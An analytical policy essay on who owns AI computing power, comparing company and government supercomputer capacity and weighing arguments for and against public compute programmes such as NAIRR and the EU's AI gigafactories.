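| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval | Main source of chips |
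|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used almost half of the five developers' total but own very little of the hardware. They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a tally by owner would show large holdings for the cloud companies and almost nothing for two of the largest users.

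The OpenAI estimate is the best supported over time, because OpenAI has published its capacity in gigawatts. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100-equivalents and found that OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain, because their parent companies also use chips for cloud customers and other products.

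By comparison, El Capitan was equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, based on its 16-bit performance. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five users, had about 14 times as much computing power. Part of the difference is that these companies use some of their computing power to serve customers, which public research machines don't do. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and running its products in 2025. But even half of OpenAI's capacity was about 20 times El Capitan's.

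El Capitan was also the fastest machine on the June 2025 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2025), ahead of Frontier and Aurora. All three belong to the US Department of Energy. El Capitan drew about 30 MW while running the benchmark. Pilz and colleagues multiply such figures by 1.5 to estimate peak power, then add an allowance for cooling. This gives about 49 MW for El Capitan, roughly a sixth of their figure for Colossus.

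In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. Private, public and mixed projects appeared in similar numbers, but nearly all the projects described as supercomputers in news reports or announcements were public or mixed. Those described as data centres were most often private.

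This doesn't contradict the 80% figure. For this comparison, Richardson and colleagues counted projects without weighting them by computing power, and they left out the United States, where most of the large private systems are. They also searched for "sovereign compute projects", a phrase that favours projects with government involvement. Their review does suggest another source of bias in the ownership study. Pilz and colleagues searched most heavily for "AI supercomputer", and if public owners use that term more than companies do, the searches would have found public systems more easily. The two datasets also overlap slightly, because Pilz and colleagues took a few entries from Richardson's project.

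Richardson and colleagues mainly wanted to know who operates the data centres, because a government may be able to regulate its own companies' operations abroad. They found that American companies operate 18% of the projects, or 48% when weighted by investment value. For projects with a reported AI use, the figures are 27% and 56%. A government can therefore have a data centre on its own territory, or own part of it, and still depend on a company that is subject to American law.

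These figures are approximate. Investment value is only a stand-in for computing power, and many of the projects were still only planned when the researchers finished collecting data in 2024. The researchers found no operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the total value. Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran about 75% by value.

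## How supporters and sceptics of public compute have used the findings

Pilz and colleagues expected the shift to private ownership to leave academic researchers with less access to the most powerful systems and governments with less knowledge of AI development. To keep governments informed, they suggested requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. Governments could also gather intelligence on other countries' computing capacity, which might later help them verify international agreements on AI. Pilz and colleagues did not call for more public ownership.

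A reporting rule would give a government the information it lacks about private supercomputers, whereas buying its own supercomputer would not.

Pilz and colleagues connect the shift to private ownership with academia's falling share of large models, which Besiroglu and colleagues measured. The ownership study covers who has the machines, however, not who trains models. A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers gives more direct evidence of a shortage. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from academia. Some computing research still needs only modest resources, though, and academics have often used small machines to develop ideas that later worked at large scale.

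### The case for public compute

Public compute is computing power that governments fund for researchers, start-ups or public bodies, whether the government owns or rents the machines. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) base their case for it on the economics of public goods. Nobody can be excluded from a public good, such as scientific knowledge or Wikipedia, and one person's use leaves no less for others. People who produce such goods earn little from them, so they can't outbid companies for chips. Governments already fund research for this reason, and Nagar and Eaves want them to treat compute as another research need.

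Their argument doesn't use the study's ownership figures. It would be just as strong if companies owned 40% of the world's compute, as long as universities couldn't afford enough chips.

Other advocates want independent scrutiny of AI companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities need enough computing capacity to test companies' claims without depending on them. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) says that companies often have more incentive to pursue market share than privacy or security. But to examine a proprietary model, outsiders need the company's permission as well as computing power. Public machines would help more with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

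Advocates also worry about dependence on a few firms. The 80% figure is weak evidence for this, because it counts both small start-ups and the largest technology companies as private. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership is better evidence, showing that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations with that much compute also decide what gets built and evaluated. But it notes that users don't govern the American and European public programmes either.

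Subsidised access to companies' models is a cheaper way to help researchers, but *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) argues that it makes them more dependent on those companies. In its sample of scientific papers, the share that extended an AI model fell from 17.0% to 14.9%, while the share that used one off the shelf rose from 17.8% to 21.4%. The paper recommends open-weight models and regional computing centres instead. Its results also suggest that hardware may not be the only obstacle. Papers with industry co-authors were more likely to extend models even after controls for funding and compute, perhaps because industry researchers bring practical know-how or because they choose to join such projects.

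Some people who usually oppose government intervention also support public compute. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls for the federal government to build AI infrastructure for researchers, although its writer identifies with techno-optimists and classical liberals. At the time, Stanford University had several hundred H100s, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year.

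Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much larger project, a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would carry out the biggest training runs together. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving those runs to large technology companies or a single state. The project would need machines as large as the leading private ones, so the cost trends in Epoch AI's study matter far more to it than to ordinary academic research.

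Even a public programme may mostly benefit industry. To prevent this, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in February 2025 that governments protect their compute strategies from industry lobbying and consider attaching conditions to access.

### American programmes and their scale

The best-known American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government-funded supercomputers, along with cloud credits and other resources donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves put its computing power at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), or roughly 5,000 H100s, and consider this too little for the country's researchers.

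Nagar and Eaves's figure matches a 2024 estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of the resources available that April. Summit supplied 87.5% of that total and was due to shut down that October, so the figure was out of date by the time they used it. Without Summit, the April resources came to about 0.47 exaFLOPS, or some 600 H100s by their conversion, although NAIRR has since added other resources. Their conversion also gives a high count, since 3.77 exaFLOPS equals about 3,800 H100s by the ownership study's 16-bit method.

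AI researchers could use only a small part of this capacity, because the machines also served other sciences. CSET estimated that AI projects had received 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, leaving out some hours that NAIRR hadn't assigned to a particular machine. At their theoretical maximum speeds, the NAIRR machines could perform that many operations in about ten days, and Colossus could in four and a half hours. Summit was also a poor fit for most academics, because applicants had to propose projects that needed at least 20% of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs.

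The task force that planned NAIRR estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, just over a third of the estimated hardware cost of Colossus. In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves still described NAIRR as a pilot.

California's plan was at an even earlier stage. In August 2025, SB 53, the bill proposing a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups called CalCompute, provided only for a commission to study the idea. Hyperdimensional had objected to an earlier version because a state programme would favour California's own researchers and might lead other states to compete for the same scarce chips.

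### Cost, obsolescence and renting

The study's growth rates support the sceptics' case. The hardware cost of the leading systems nearly doubled every year, and new systems soon fall behind. If the leading systems keep improving 2.5× a year, a machine that matches the leader when it opens will have 6% of the new leader's performance after three years and 1% after five. Frontier, a government machine, was the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2023. By March 2025 it had 7% of Colossus's 16-bit performance.

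That is a serious problem for a government that wants to compete with the largest AI companies. It matters less for research that needs a fixed amount of computing, since Frontier was as fast in 2025 as in 2023.

Renting avoids the risk of owning outdated hardware. However, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) finds that commercial clouds can meet the needs of advanced research but tend to be "prohibitively expensive". Hyperdimensional argues that renting costs significantly more than owning in the long run.

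Commercial figures suggest that owning machines costs less than renting them if they are in constant use. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, estimates that a 100 MW data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for large American sites imply a capital cost of about $38 million per megawatt, or $3.8 billion for a site of that size. Customers' payments would cover that cost in about 19 months. Operating costs and falling rental prices would lengthen the payback period, but a public owner that kept its machines busy for several years could probably save money, while renting is better for short or irregular projects.

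In the October 2024 essay *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, rejects a proposal for the US government to build its own AI systems, including the data centres and models, as a rival to the AI industry. The essay argues that the government can't match industry's pay or working conditions for experts, and that a budget dispute in Congress could leave a data centre full of expensive GPUs idle. But Lockwood praises the existing supercomputing programmes of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which rely heavily on contractors. The objections therefore apply much more strongly to Belfield's kind of project than to shared research machines.

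### Europe's gigafactories and the question of demand

The European Union's plans are much larger than NAIRR. The European Commission wants 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. At the minimum size, the five gigafactories together would have ten times the European Union's total computing power in the study's dataset, but less than half of what Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

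A €20 billion fund is meant to cover about a third of the gigafactories' capital cost, which implies a total of about €60 billion, or about €12 billion per site. That is more than the estimated $10.5 billion capital cost of Colossus, which had 200,000 chips. The sites would therefore be either well above the minimum size or unusually expensive.

*Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, cites the rise in companies' share from 40% to 80%. Sieker attributes the shift to demand for large AI workloads and argues that the European Commission has planned the supply of computing power without establishing who would use it.

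Private builders usually avoid idle chips by signing up an "anchor customer", typically a leading AI developer that uses most of the site, or by renting capacity to many smaller clients. The Commission wants the gigafactories to train and run frontier models, so they would need anchor customers. Europe has few candidates. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, and only two were European. Both came from Mistral, which already had a private partner for a large site in France.

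Sieker therefore recommends redesigning the gigafactories to serve many companies, start-ups and universities. The gigafactories would probably no longer train frontier models, and they would have to compete with "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. Neoclouds are often cheaper, and some, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a public site couldn't rely on European ownership to attract customers. The brief suggests that gigafactories offer technical support and ready-made software as well as chips. It also recommends that applicants for funding estimate demand and provide evidence of it, such as letters of intent from future users.

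This is good evidence that Europe lacks anchor customers, but weaker evidence that it lacks demand. Sieker acknowledges that demand from ordinary companies is hard to assess. A shortage of compute may also be one reason Europe has so few leading AI developers, as the Commission believes, and letters of intent would not capture demand from companies that don't exist yet.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more concerned about speed. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $543 million over its lifetime, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December. Also in June 2025, the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its gigafactories. A year later, it had delayed its formal call for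 proposals and nobody had started construction.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections and avoid spending "scarce public funds on a lucrative industry". That is a reasonable objection to subsidies for commercial data centres, but not to Nagar and Eaves's case, which rests on research that isn't lucrative for the people who do it.

### From a share of the dataset to a share of the world

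Many people who repeat the 80% figure don't mention that it covers only the study's dataset. Sieker calls it a share of "global AI compute". In a personal essay, Uzwyshyn writes that governments and universities controlled 60% of "the world's AI supercomputing capacity" in 2019, and calls the change since then a "corporate conquest".

The mistake partly comes from the study's own publicity. In the web version, Pilz and colleagues qualify their findings with "in our dataset", but the line under the title says that companies own "80% of all AI supercomputers". That wording also makes a share of performance look like a share of machines.

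The mistake matters little for 2025 but more for 2019, because the dataset is a much weaker guide to the world total for that year. Uzwyshyn's claim that the public share was 60% in 2019 therefore has little support.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar change to the national figures. They write that almost three-quarters of "the world's advanced AI computing clusters" were in the United States in May 2025. The Epoch AI page they link to gives the figure as a share of "global GPU cluster performance", so Epoch AI had already dropped the reference to its dataset, and the Carnegie paper then replaced performance with clusters. The number is probably about right, because Epoch AI's later data on chip imports give a similar one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use it to argue that the American lead is large but fragile and that democracies should build data centres faster, but they draw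 no conclusion from it about public ownership.

Human Progress, a website about improvements in human life, reposted the study's main findings, including the qualifier "in our dataset". The choice to repost them suggests that the editors see growth in computing power as progress, but they added no comment. The findings don't show whether private ownership made people better off.

### What a public majority would require

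Suppose that governments wanted to restore the 60% share that the public sector had in the dataset in 2019. In March 2025, private systems had about 80 units of capacity for every 15 public ones. Leaving out mixed systems and keeping private capacity fixed:

public capacity needed: 80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120 units

increase: 120 ÷ 15 = 8 times

The extra 105 units would equal six to seven systems the size of Colossus, and the hardware would cost about $46 billion at the study's estimated price. The real increase would probably have to be larger, because the dataset seems to cover public systems better than private ones. If it contained 60% of public capacity and 12% of private capacity, the public sector would need 40 times the capacity it had.

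Keeping the majority would be even harder. If private capacity kept growing 2.7× a year and public capacity 1.8×, the rates Epoch AI measured, the public share would fall to 50% within a year of the purchase and 40% within two.

Neither Nagar and Eaves nor Sieker proposes that the public sector own most computing capacity, and research doesn't require it. Much private capacity serves customers, and a government can support universities without matching the computers that run commercial chatbots. A machine with 100,000 H100s, the minimum size of a gigafactory, could give 1,000 research groups 100 chips each at all times, 25 times what a typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. Its hardware would cost about $3.5 billion at Colossus's estimated price per chip. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of its theoretical maximum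 speed, the machine could perform that many in about six days.

Adding this machine to the dataset would raise the public share from 15% to only about 21%. A government could raise the share just as much by buying a computer of the same size for weapons research, which would not benefit most academics.
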